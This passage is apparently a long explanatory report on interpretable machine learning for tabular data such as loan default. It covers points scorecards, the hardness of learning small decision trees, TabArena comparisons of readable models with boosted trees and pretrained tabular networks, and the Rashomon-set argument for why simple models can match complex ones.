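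The twelve loans show why pairs matter. When the model uses only single curves, those for income and repayment stay flat. It predicts a 2/3 chance of default for borrowers with a late payment and 1/3 for the rest, so it makes the same four errors as the greedy tree. The remaining squared error is 2.67. Boxes for income and repayment would remove 2.37 of it, and boxes for the other two pairs would remove none. FAST therefore picks the right pair, and the model can then classify all twelve loans correctly. FAST would still miss a pattern that needed three columns, just as single curves miss this one.

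### Scores that fit on a card

The bank's three-rule list from the introduction also works as a points card:

| Applicant | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Three or more late payments in the past year | 2 |
| Debts above 60% of yearly income | 2 |
| Under six months in the present job | 1 |
| Wants more than a third of a year's income | 1 |

If the card predicts default at 2 points or more, it gives the same output as the list for every applicant. Unlike the list, it also ranks them. Doctors have long used such cards. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke.

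To learn a card from data, one can minimise the model's average logistic loss (which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily) plus λ times the number of conditions on the card. The points must be whole numbers, say from −5 to 5. With 20 possible conditions, there are 11²⁰ possible cards, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰.

Fitting an ordinary weighted sum and rounding its weights to whole numbers is a shortcut that can badly distort the model. Suppose ten conditions each have a weight of 0.4. They all round to zero, even though an applicant who meets all ten has about 55 times the odds of default of one who meets none. Multiplying all the weights by 2.5 before rounding would fix this case, but in other cases no single multiplier may suit every weight.

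RiskSLIM, by Ustun and Rudin, finds the best card exactly, again with branch and bound. It replaces the curved loss with flat surfaces that touch it from below, which leaves a simpler problem in whole numbers. It solves that problem, adds another flat surface where the approximation was too low, and repeats until the lower bound meets the best card's score. FasterRisk, a later method from Rudin's group, is faster but doesn't prove that its card is the best. It first finds several good small sets of weights that need not be whole numbers, then tries different multipliers for each set before rounding the weights.

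### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) showed in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even when the learner can invent any input and ask for the correct output. The difficulty is therefore not only that a fixed table leaves out the most informative cases. The problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may get a small fixed share of inputs wrong. The bank could use such queries to look for a small tree that imitates its ensemble, since it can run the ensemble on made-up applicants.

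The proof starts with the vertex cover problem. On a map of towns and roads, a *vertex cover* is a set of towns that includes at least one end of every road. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, and so is finding one very close to the smallest size. Koch and colleagues turn the map into a function with one yes-or-no input per town. The function outputs "yes" only if the towns marked "yes" are exactly the two ends of one road.

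A tree can compute this function by checking the towns in a cover one by one. If none of them is marked, the output is "no", because every road has an end in the cover. If one is marked, the tree checks the towns connected to that town by road. For n towns, m roads and a cover of k towns, a tree with k + m + mn leaves is enough. If every cover has at least k′ towns, every tree that computes the function needs at least k′ + m leaves.

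The term mn is large enough to hide the difference between k and k′, so the researchers padded the function with ℓ extra blocks of inputs. This changes the two numbers to (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn and (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m). When ℓ is large, mn hardly matters, and the size of the smallest tree shows whether the map has a small cover. A fast way to find the smallest tree would therefore also solve the cover problem quickly. Queries don't help, because anyone with the map can compute the function's output without knowing a good cover. Older proofs built the function from the solution to the hard problem, so nobody could have answered the queries without solving it first.

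This left open whether a tree twice as large as necessary might be easy to find. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that it isn't, and that the same holds for any constant factor. They assume that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly, as nearly all researchers believe. They combine r separate copies of a function into a new one that outputs "yes" when an odd number of the copies do. If it is hard to tell whether one copy needs a tree of size s or 1.01s, then for r copies the gap becomes 1.01ʳ, which passes 2 at r = 70. Most of the work was in proving that the gap grows this way, because a single tree might have handled all the copies together with far fewer leaves.

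A 1989 method by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler is faster than exhaustive search and works for any distribution of inputs. But if the data has n columns and the smallest tree has s leaves, the method may return a tree with as many as n^O(log s) leaves, which can be far too many to read.

### What changed in 2026

All these results concern learners that must return a small tree. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) drops this requirement and lets the learner return any program that predicts well. Its hardness results assume that *learning with errors*, a problem behind much of modern cryptography, is hard to solve even given a very long time.

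Each training example in the proof is an encrypted bit, and the outcome to predict is the bit itself. Anyone with the secret key can decrypt each message by looking up a few entries in a large table, and a small tree can do the same. A learner that predicted the outcomes well would therefore break the encryption. Under the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, no learner can handle trees with up to N leaves over N columns in time N^o(log N/(log log N)²), which is close to the N^O(log N) of the 1989 method. Giving up on a readable model would not help the bank on data like this, because no fast learner could find an accurate black box either.

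Many precise lower bounds in the theory relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables n. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH, which weakened that part of the theory. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean.

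The NP-hardness results of Koch and colleagues don't depend on ETH and still hold. But their 2023 comment that even a subexponential algorithm is unlikely has lost much of its support. The same is true of some older results that used ETH to show that, for learners that see only random examples, even trees much larger than the smallest are hard to find.

*Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) includes a theorem that depends only partly on ETH. It states that, if ETH holds, the time to find a tree of size s must grow roughly like the input size raised to a power proportional to s. This bound no longer follows, because ETH has been refuted. The theorem also states that the problem is *W[1]-hard*. This result still holds, and it is strong evidence that a small s alone doesn't make the search easy.

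None of this makes trees faster to find in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Ordinary data

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular bank's table may be much easier. The proofs use functions built from maps, whose trees grow with the number of columns. If the bank never wants more than three questions in a row, the (2k)ᵈ bound grows only with the cube of the number of columns, and a computer can handle a few hundred columns.

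Solvers can also handle small cases of other NP-hard problems about trees. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) looks for the smallest tree that gives the same outputs as an existing one. The method turns each leaf of the existing tree into a row, with blanks in the columns that the path to that leaf doesn't check. It then uses an optimal-tree solver to find a smaller tree that gives the right output for every row, whatever values fill the blanks. This is practical when the original tree is small.

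Assumptions about the inputs can also make the problem easier. Koch and colleagues note that an algorithm can find small trees in nearly polynomial time if every combination of answers is equally common and the learner may ask queries. In *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) allow some answers to be more common than others, as long as the columns are independent. They prove a limit on the size of the tree that a greedy learner needs to come close to the right function.

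This limit is far too loose to guarantee a readable tree. If a balanced tree with eight leaves computes the function exactly, and the bank accepts 10% error, the theorem's limit for the greedy tree is about 8 trillion leaves. Real columns, such as income and debt, also aren't independent.

The greedy learner in the theorem differs from CART too. It picks the column with the most *influence*, meaning the one where redrawing the value at random most often changes the output. For the mismatch rule behind the twelve loans, late payment has no influence, so this learner would start with income or repayment and find the best tree. But measuring influence requires changing one of an applicant's answers and observing the new outcome. The bank can do this with its ensemble but not with a real borrower.

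## How much accuracy do readable models give up, and when is that worth it?

On tables with meaningful columns, the best readable models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes, though black boxes do better in most direct comparisons. Replacing boosted trees with a generalized additive model (GAM) typically raises the error by a few percent in relative terms. The gap is probably larger against the newest pretrained networks, and it can be enormous on images.

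### Studies that find a small gap or none

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 benchmark tables. They tuned all of them extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data. This contradicts the view that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but because the conclusion only rules out a strict trade-off, a black box could still win on most tables by small margins.

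Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) mainly tested explanations of black boxes in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, but they also fitted a GAM and a weighted sum for comparison. They tuned four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) and tested everything on 20 random splits of each table. On the eight tables with a yes-or-no outcome, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, the GAM 0.900 and the weighted sum 0.883.

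In other words, out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the black boxes would put 83 in the wrong order, the GAM 100 and the weighted sum 117. Giving each column a curve instead of a single weight therefore closed half the gap. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions between columns, since their GAM had no terms for pairs of columns. A GAM with those terms might close some of it. But the gap could also be wider in practice, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and a bank would pick the best one for its table.

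Some readable models are also more accurate than others. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 137 tables where the outcome is a number and 79 where it is yes or no. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), the GAM learner described earlier, ranked first on the tables with numeric outcomes. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came second, though its scores were not significantly different from the EBM's. Ordinary decision trees and weighted sums did worse.

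For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM did slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes, a simple method, did clearly worse, but the results of the rest overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best on a table from properties such as its size and class balance. This worked for numerical outcomes but mostly failed for yes-or-no ones. Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a bank that wants to predict it has to try several readable models on its own data.

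The smallest models also take more computing time to train. In a study by Billa and colleagues, provably optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary trees. They had far fewer nodes and were nearly as accurate, although the study limited the ordinary trees to six questions in a row. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy readable models give up.

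### A ranking with a clear order

The best evidence on that comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that its creators still update. They went through 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, tables made from images, artificial data and tables where a random split into training and test rows makes no sense. Several of the 51 concern credit, including one on credit card defaults.

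For most models, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and also blended the predictions from several settings. They treated the EBM fairly, since its developers supplied the range of settings to try, and its results were slightly better because some of its runs went past the one-hour training limit.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. On each table, the model with the lower error beats the other. The gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model:

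share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model rated 400 points above another wins about ten times for every loss to it. The benchmark sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

The table below shows each model at its best setting. The June 2026 ratings come from the official leaderboard, as copied by Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. The last column measures error, as explained below.

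| Model | Elo at launch, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 | Improvability at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained network) | – | 1,673 | – |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 1,513 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 1,433 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 1,417 | 7.6% |
| EBM (readable) | 1,292 | 1,272 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1,201 | 1,171 | 14.9% |

LightGBM uses boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In June 2026 it was 161 points ahead of the EBM, so it should beat the EBM on about 72% of tables. At launch, though, some version of the EBM beat every other entry on two of the 51 tables.

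In the last row, the EBM did a little better than a tuned random forest, which is much like the bank's ensemble of 500 voting trees. The bank might therefore lose no accuracy by switching to an EBM, although the EBM would be less accurate than the boosted trees the bank could have used instead.

TabArena's EBM entry also blends several EBMs. Averaging the probabilities from several GAMs doesn't generally give another GAM, so the blend may not reduce to one set of curves. Using only the EBM with the single best setting seems to lose little accuracy, because its improvability was 15.0%, compared with 14.4% for the blend.

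### How large the errors are

An Elo gap doesn't measure how much two models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model puts 100 of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers in the wrong order on every table, and another puts 101. The first wins every time, so its rating ends up much higher, even though no bank would notice one more mistake per 1,000 pairs.

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added imaginary models to TabArena. A model that placed sixth on every table could top the Elo ranking, while one that came first on more than half of the tables and last on the others didn't make the top ten. Elo therefore favors consistent models, which makes it a sensible way to choose a default but of little help in choosing a model for a particular table.

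Ratings also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, so the gap between LightGBM and the EBM can shrink even if the EBM doesn't improve. The gap shrank from 240 points at launch to 161 in June 2026.

TabArena's measure of size is *improvability*, the percentage by which the best model's error on a table is lower than the given model's:

improvability = (model's error − best error) / model's error

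The benchmark averages this over all tables, and at launch the average was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC, the share of pairs put in the wrong order. If the best model for a table put 100 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, then at those averages LightGBM would get about 109 wrong and the EBM about 117.

Even this overstates the typical gap. In *New LBs*, LennartPurucker posted data files for an early version of the leaderboard, with separate results for the 38 classification tables. On those tables, the EBM's mean improvability was 14.9% and its median was 8.2%, compared with 9.8% and 5.1% for LightGBM. In the same example, the medians correspond to about 109 wrong pairs for the EBM and 105 for LightGBM. The means are higher because both models, especially the EBM, fall far short of the best on a minority of tables.

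This mostly reconciles the result from Kruschel and colleagues with the ranking. LightGBM beats the EBM on roughly three tables out of four, usually by a margin that many users would accept, and occasionally by a lot. Researchers studying 20 such tables could easily find no strict trade-off. The margins may be small partly because noise in the outcomes limits every model, as discussed in the next section. The large losses could come from patterns involving three or more columns, which an EBM can't represent, but we can't confirm that from the averages.

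These figures apply only to GAMs. The leaderboard had no rule lists or small optimal trees, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model like the bank's three rules gives up. The simplest readable entry, a weighted sum, did much worse than the EBM, with a mean improvability of 29.2% on the classification tables.

### Pretrained networks for tables

The black boxes have recently improved. A *tabular foundation model* is a network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. The bank gives it the 10,000 old loans and the new applicants, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training.

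The training tables are often artificial. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) generate theirs with a program that draws a random network of causes and effects, picks a random function for each link, and computes the resulting quantities. Some of these become columns, one becomes the outcome, and others stay hidden. The program discards tables whose outcome can't be predicted from the columns. After training on enough of the remaining tables, the model has learned a general way to make predictions from labelled rows.

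Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) presents one of the best-known models of this kind, which has 53 million parameters for classification. Its last step compares a new row with the training rows and averages their outcomes, giving the most similar rows more weight. This step resembles the nearest-neighbour method, which some researchers count as transparent, but nobody can follow the earlier layers of the network, which determine how similar two rows are.

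In June 2026 TabPFN-3 was 401 points above the EBM, or about ten wins to one. By the end of October TabPFN-3 was no longer near the top. Cheng and colleagues list 99 entries, with a newer foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, at 1,957 points, TabPFN-3 at 1,626 and LightGBM at about 1,411. Kumo-Tabular's improvability was 4.4%. LightGBM's was 17.1%, about twice what it had been at launch, presumably because the best model on each table had become much better. A readable model may now be well behind the best models even if it matches boosted trees, a result many people would have taken as proof that readability doesn't reduce accuracy.

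Here too, the typical gain is smaller than you might expect from the ranking. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports how much lower each model's error was than a tuned neural network's on BeyondArena, a different benchmark with 142 tables. The median reduction was 6.0% for Kumo-Tabular and 1.3% for a variant of LightGBM. The LightGBM variant was ahead on large tables and on tables where related rows had to stay together when the researchers split the data. So a bank with millions of loans can't assume that the newest network will beat its boosted trees.

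### Images and text

All these comparisons depend on columns that mean something on their own. For example, a late payment is evidence about a borrower whatever the other columns contain. But a single pixel isn't evidence of much, because the same object can appear anywhere in a picture and in any light. A GAM trained on photographs would have a curve for each pixel, and nobody could learn anything from reading those curves.

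The loss of accuracy is also far greater on images. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) compared many methods on images of handwritten digits in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. A weighted sum of the pixels got 12% of the test digits wrong, while their neural network got less than 1% wrong. The images were small, centred and black-and-white, which makes them among the easiest to recognise.

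Text falls somewhere in between. Individual words carry meaning, so a weighted sum of word counts can sort articles by topic fairly well. But it can't distinguish "the bank sued the borrower" from "the borrower sued the bank". For images, researchers have instead tried to make parts of the network readable, which a later section covers.

### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

In the 2019 journal version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models wherever they can, partly because doing so can help accuracy. Benchmarks compare algorithms on a fixed dataset, but in a real project people look at a first model, notice something odd, fix the data or add a column, and fit the model again. Rudin expects this process to work better when people can read the model, and thinks the gain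 can outweigh the small differences in accuracy between algorithms.

TabArena can't test this argument because it uses each table as given. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that improving the columns could raise accuracy and change the ranking. Such work uncovered the heart-rate error in the pneumonia data and the features that the manhole project discarded. Still, a team could use a readable model to clean up its data and then train a black box on the result, so the argument supports building a readable model more than deploying one.

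Rudin also worries about mistakes in the inputs. COMPAS uses more than 100 items of information, and a typing error in one of them can affect someone's liberty. A defendant can check a rule about age and prior offences in a minute. The short rule list from the Florida records was about as accurate as COMPAS, so Rudin sees no justification for COMPAS's opacity.

Rudin discussed two legal rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The TabArena results suggest that the effect of the first rule would depend heavily on the meaning of "equally accurate". It would forbid many black boxes if a 3% difference in error counts as a tie, and few otherwise. The second rule avoids this problem, and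 complying with it takes the developer little time, since an EBM with default settings trains in seconds per 1,000 rows.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs, because tests showed that they worked. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that people in medicine should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and that choosing a less accurate system just because it is simpler puts patients at risk.

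The pneumonia case is an obvious objection to London, since the model would have passed a test on held-out patients despite its asthma fault. London can answer that such a test measured how well the model predicted deaths under the usual care, whereas the hospital wanted to know whom it could safely send home. A trial of the model in use would have measured that.

That answer seems correct, but it makes London's position much more demanding. Drug trials are expensive, and few organisations run anything similar for a prediction model. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If nobody will run the right test, reading the model may be the only way to find such a fault before it does harm. London's case is strong when someone will run that test, and a hospital would then need a good reason to prefer the model that did worse.

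*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) points out that a patient's outcome depends on what doctors and patients do with a prediction, as well as on its accuracy. Doctors may ignore an accurate system they don't understand, or follow it when they shouldn't. A less accurate system that doctors use well could therefore help patients more.

This is possible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and the apartment experiments offer little support for it, though doctors might do better than lay people. The disagreement between Rudin and London therefore depends largely on how much accuracy the readable model loses on the actual task and how many errors people catch because they can read it, both of which can be measured.

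Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest that if a lender or hospital used a black box and explained its predictions afterwards with SHAP, the explanations would convey little more than a GAM. SHAP is a popular method that divides each prediction into contributions from the separate columns. Selbæk and Hammer turned its output into a predictor by adding up the average contribution of each column's value. This predictor had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.900 for the GAM. The black box was more accurate than both, but the extra accuracy came from interactions that the explanation left out.

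### A break-even calculation

Suppose the bank makes 10,000 decisions. A readable model gets 800 wrong and a black box gets 750 wrong. If nobody can correct the black box, the loan officers must correct 50 of the readable model's 800 errors, or 6.25%, to match the black box's accuracy.

That is a low bar, but the assumption behind it is generous to the readable model. Loan officers can catch some of a black box's errors too, because they know things about applicants that aren't in the table. If they correct a share c of its 750 errors, the share of the readable model's errors that they need to correct is

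1 − (750/800) × (1 − c)

| Share of the black box's errors corrected | Share of the readable model's errors needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.25% |
| 5% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 25.0% |

Because the black box makes fewer errors to begin with, the readable model leaves fewer uncaught only if being able to read it helps officers catch enough more of them. In the apartment experiments, people caught no more errors when they could read the model.

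Officers also overrule some correct predictions. If they overturn 1% of the readable model's 9,200 correct predictions, they add 92 errors. They would then have to catch 142 of the model's original 800 errors, or about 18%, to match a black box that nobody overrules. A bank that counts only the successful corrections will overestimate how much its officers improve accuracy.

The 6.25% is the relative difference between the two error rates, so it is only roughly comparable with the TabArena results, which mostly don't count wrong decisions. LightGBM's error was about 7% lower than the EBM's by the launch averages, and about 3% lower by the medians for classification, so the invented bank is fairly typical. Moving from LightGBM to Kumo-Tabular in October 2026 would reduce the error by about another 13% on average. If the EBM is still as far behind LightGBM as it was in 2025, officers would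 need to catch nearly a fifth of the EBM's errors to match the best foundation model.

Reading a model can reduce errors much faster when an expert finds a fault in the model itself. Suppose that one bad rule causes 60 of the 800 errors. If an expert finds and repairs it before the bank uses the model, the total falls to 740, fewer than the black box makes, and no loan officer has to notice anything. The pneumonia team used its readable model this way. This works only if the model has such a fault and the expert recognises it.

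Errors also differ in cost. Say a missed default costs the bank $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $1,000. If the readable model's 800 errors are 200 missed defaults and 600 good borrowers turned away, they cost $2.6 million. If the black box's 750 errors are 260 missed defaults and 490 good borrowers turned away, they cost $3.09 million, so the model with more errors is cheaper. With a different mix of errors, the black box could just as easily be cheaper. The bank can also adjust either model's cutoff for predicting default to suit these costs, and it should do so for both models before comparing them.

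The bank can measure the catch rates on old loans whose outcomes it knows. It would have some officers review them with the readable model and others with the black box, then count the errors each group leaves. It could also have either model pass its doubtful cases to the officers (a later section covers how), so that they spend their time on the applicants where a second look is most likely to help.

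## When can a simple model match a complex one?

Readable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes on most tabular datasets but far less accurate on images. Rudin's research group attributes the difference to noise, meaning chance in the outcomes that no column can predict. When chance decides much of the outcome, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but it also requires that some simple models can come close to the complex ones, which noise doesn't guarantee.

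### Breiman's claim and Rudin's reply

Breiman (2001) argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and named this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for readability and a B for prediction. Random forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for readability. In his tests on ten datasets, the forest made fewer errors than a single CART tree every time. These are five of them:

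| Dataset | Forest's error | Single tree's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |

The same paper describes the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models often have nearly the same error. Breiman named it after a Japanese film whose witnesses tell conflicting stories about one event. With 30 columns, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a weighted sum, and usually many of these models fit almost as well as the best one. Breiman also found that removing 2–3% of the rows could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He used these findings to criticize statisticians who fit one model and treat it as a description of how nature works.

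Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect undermines Breiman's other claim, because when many models fit a table of data well, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin adds that Breiman judged all trees by CART, which doesn't search for the best tree, and that he seems to have counted only CART trees and linear models as simple. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already objected in a published comment on Breiman's paper, citing one of the company's datasets on which a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception.

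Breiman's table partly supports Rudin. On the diabetes data, even the forest misclassifies 24% of cases, presumably because the measurements leave much to chance, and it beats the single tree by only about one percentage point. On digits and letters, where a clear image leaves little doubt about the answer, the single tree makes roughly three times as many errors as the forest. The glass data doesn't fit this pattern, but it has only 214 rows for six classes.

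Newer trees do better on noisy data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models on loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black boxes. Boosted trees predicted 72.3% of the outcomes correctly, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% and logistic regression 73.1%, with about two points of variation between test splits. A single tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The models relied on different columns. Scrambling the ExternalRiskEstimate column raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but a readable additive model's loss by only 1%.

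Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, list eight tables of recidivism and credit data on which trees with four to ten leaves match the accuracy of black boxes. But if few borrowers default, even a model that predicts repayment for everyone has high accuracy. A tree with five leaves also assigns at most five risk levels, so it ranks applicants coarsely. That may be one reason benchmarks that score rankings show a small gap between simple and complex models where Rudin's group finds none.

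### How noise produces many good models

The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a class that is nearly as good as the best one:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

Here F is the hypothesis class, L(f) is the share of training rows that model f gets wrong, and θ (theta) is the margin. If the bank's best three-rule list gets 12% of the old loans wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every list that gets at most 13% wrong. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that is in the set.

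Noise can enlarge the set directly. Suppose chance flips each outcome with probability ρ (rho), which is below one half. A model whose error was p then has error

p′ = p(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

With ρ = 0.2, errors of 5% and 6.5% become 23% and 23.9%. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, so the second model falls within a one-point margin. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, proved that flips like these never shrink the set of models with near-best true error. The set may stay the same, since there may be no model just outside the margin.

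The source of the noise matters. If luck really decides some defaults, the bank will see the smaller gap in practice. But if clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the second model is still 1.5 points worse at predicting what borrowers actually do, and a test on the faulty records understates the gap.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer route that includes the analyst's choices. It starts with the variance of the loss. A model's loss on one row is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the loss of a model with error p has variance p(1 − p). In the example above, the variance of the first model's loss rises from 0.048 to 0.177.

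Higher variance makes it harder to judge a model from a sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model whose true error is near the best satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) ln(M/δ) + √[ (2σ²/n) ln(M/δ) ]

where n is the number of rows, M is the number of such models and σ² is the largest variance among them. For 10,000 loans, a million models and δ = 0.05, the rise in variance moves this limit from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Strictly, this shows only that the guarantee gets weaker. The actual overfitting could stay the same.

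The next step is to assume that an analyst who sees a model do worse on held-out data than on training data will switch to a smaller class of models. Semenova and colleagues imitated such an analyst on four real tabular datasets, using cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out rows) to choose the depth of CART decision trees. The chosen trees became shallower as the researchers added noise to the outcomes.

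Finally, a smaller class tends to have a higher Rashomon ratio. The researchers calculated ratios for 19 datasets and found that they fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more columns. They also proved this for trees with yes-or-no columns. They assumed that some columns are so poor that no tree using only those is near-best, and that each leaf in every near-best tree gets at least θn more rows right than wrong.

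They consider both conditions typical in practice, but the one about leaves is hard to meet. With 10,000 loans and θ = 0.01, every leaf needs a surplus of 100 correct predictions. A full tree with seven levels of questions has 128 leaves, so it would need at least 12,800 loans.

A high ratio is also weak evidence of accuracy, because it compares models only with the best in their own class. A class whose only model predicts repayment for everyone has a ratio of 100%. To show that a smaller class is good enough, the analyst has to test it on held-out data. With more data, that test may favour a larger class, however noisy the outcomes are. With a million loans, the limit of 2.6 points falls to about 0.25, so the analyst has much less reason to simplify.

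### Why one of the good models might be simple

The last part of the argument comes from a 2022 paper by Semenova and colleagues. It assumes that every near-best complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that moving a distance δ changes the loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K. If several near-best complex models are all more than 2δ apart, each must have a different simple model within δ of it. So if the set of near-best models has room for many complex models this far apart, there are also many simple models with nearly the same accuracy. Rudin and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that a simple model is nearby when the data are in tables, since shallow trees can approximate deeper ones.

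The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Because the assumption also applies to the best complex model, some simple model has a loss at most Kδ higher than that model's, even if the Rashomon set is tiny. The size of the set matters more when simple models are scattered and there may be none close to the best complex model.

Semenova and colleagues calculated how large the set must be if the simple models are a random sample of the complex class. With 100,000 simple models, a Rashomon ratio of 0.0053% gives at least a 99% chance that the set contains one of them. But for trees with seven levels on 38 real datasets, even the estimated ratios they called large were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models, and the bank's class of three-rule lists has only 16 million. The size of the set therefore can't explain why a short list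 does well. Simple models must be more likely to fall in the set than randomly chosen complex ones, perhaps because people tend to record columns that are informative on their own.

In the same experiments, wherever the ratio was large, five learners of varying complexity had accuracies within about five percentage points of each other, which was also the margin θ. For a bank that makes 10,000 decisions, a five-point difference means 500 extra errors, ten times the gap in the break-even example. Large ratios also occurred on datasets with little noise, and the learners sometimes had similar accuracy even when the ratio was small. Similar scores from several learners are easy to check for and suggest that a search for a simple model may be worth the computing time, but they don't prove that an accurate one exists.

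Having many good models is useful. Algorithms can now list all the near-best small trees for a table, and the bank could keep only those that satisfy its contract on late payments. The drawback for applicants is that equally accurate models can treat the same person differently. Two models that each get 13% of applicants wrong can disagree about up to 26% of applicants. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) treats this as a problem of arbitrary decisions, because a person's result may depend on which good model an institution happened to choose.

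### Clean labels and pretrained networks

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Recognizing a chair in a photograph involves little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. A complex model can therefore get close to zero error, and a simple one has to reproduce a complicated function to match it. Wide gaps between the classes can help the simple model. Rudin and colleagues say that almost any method does well on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have little noise. However, a weighted sum of pixels made far more errors on such digits than a neural network did.

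A black box's outputs are also free of noise, because the bank's ensemble always gives the same answer for the same row. Approximating it with a small model will therefore usually lose accuracy, even if a small model trained on the original loans would do as well as the ensemble. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes a function, which makes the result almost true by definition. If the explanation and the model never differed, they would be the same function and therefore equally complex. The theorem doesn't establish how often they differ, which could be on half of all applicants or on one in a million.

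Rudin goes further and writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". By October 2026 that claim was hard to defend in general, because pretrained networks such as Kumo-Tabular had overtaken boosted trees on TabArena. But the published averages don't separate noisy tables from clean ones, so most of the networks' lead could come from the clean ones.

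Still, this argument doesn't fully cover pretrained networks. Noise gives small classes an advantage because a large class overfits a small sample. A pretrained network has already learned from a huge number of other tables, so it can favour plausible patterns without being small or readable, and it doesn't have to learn everything from the bank's 10,000 loans.

Noise limits how accurate any model can be. If chance makes 10% of outcomes unpredictable and a readable model gets 10.5% wrong, a better model can lower the error rate by at most half a percentage point. But the bank doesn't know the lowest achievable error rate. If several models have the same score, they may have reached that limit, or they may all have missed the same pattern.

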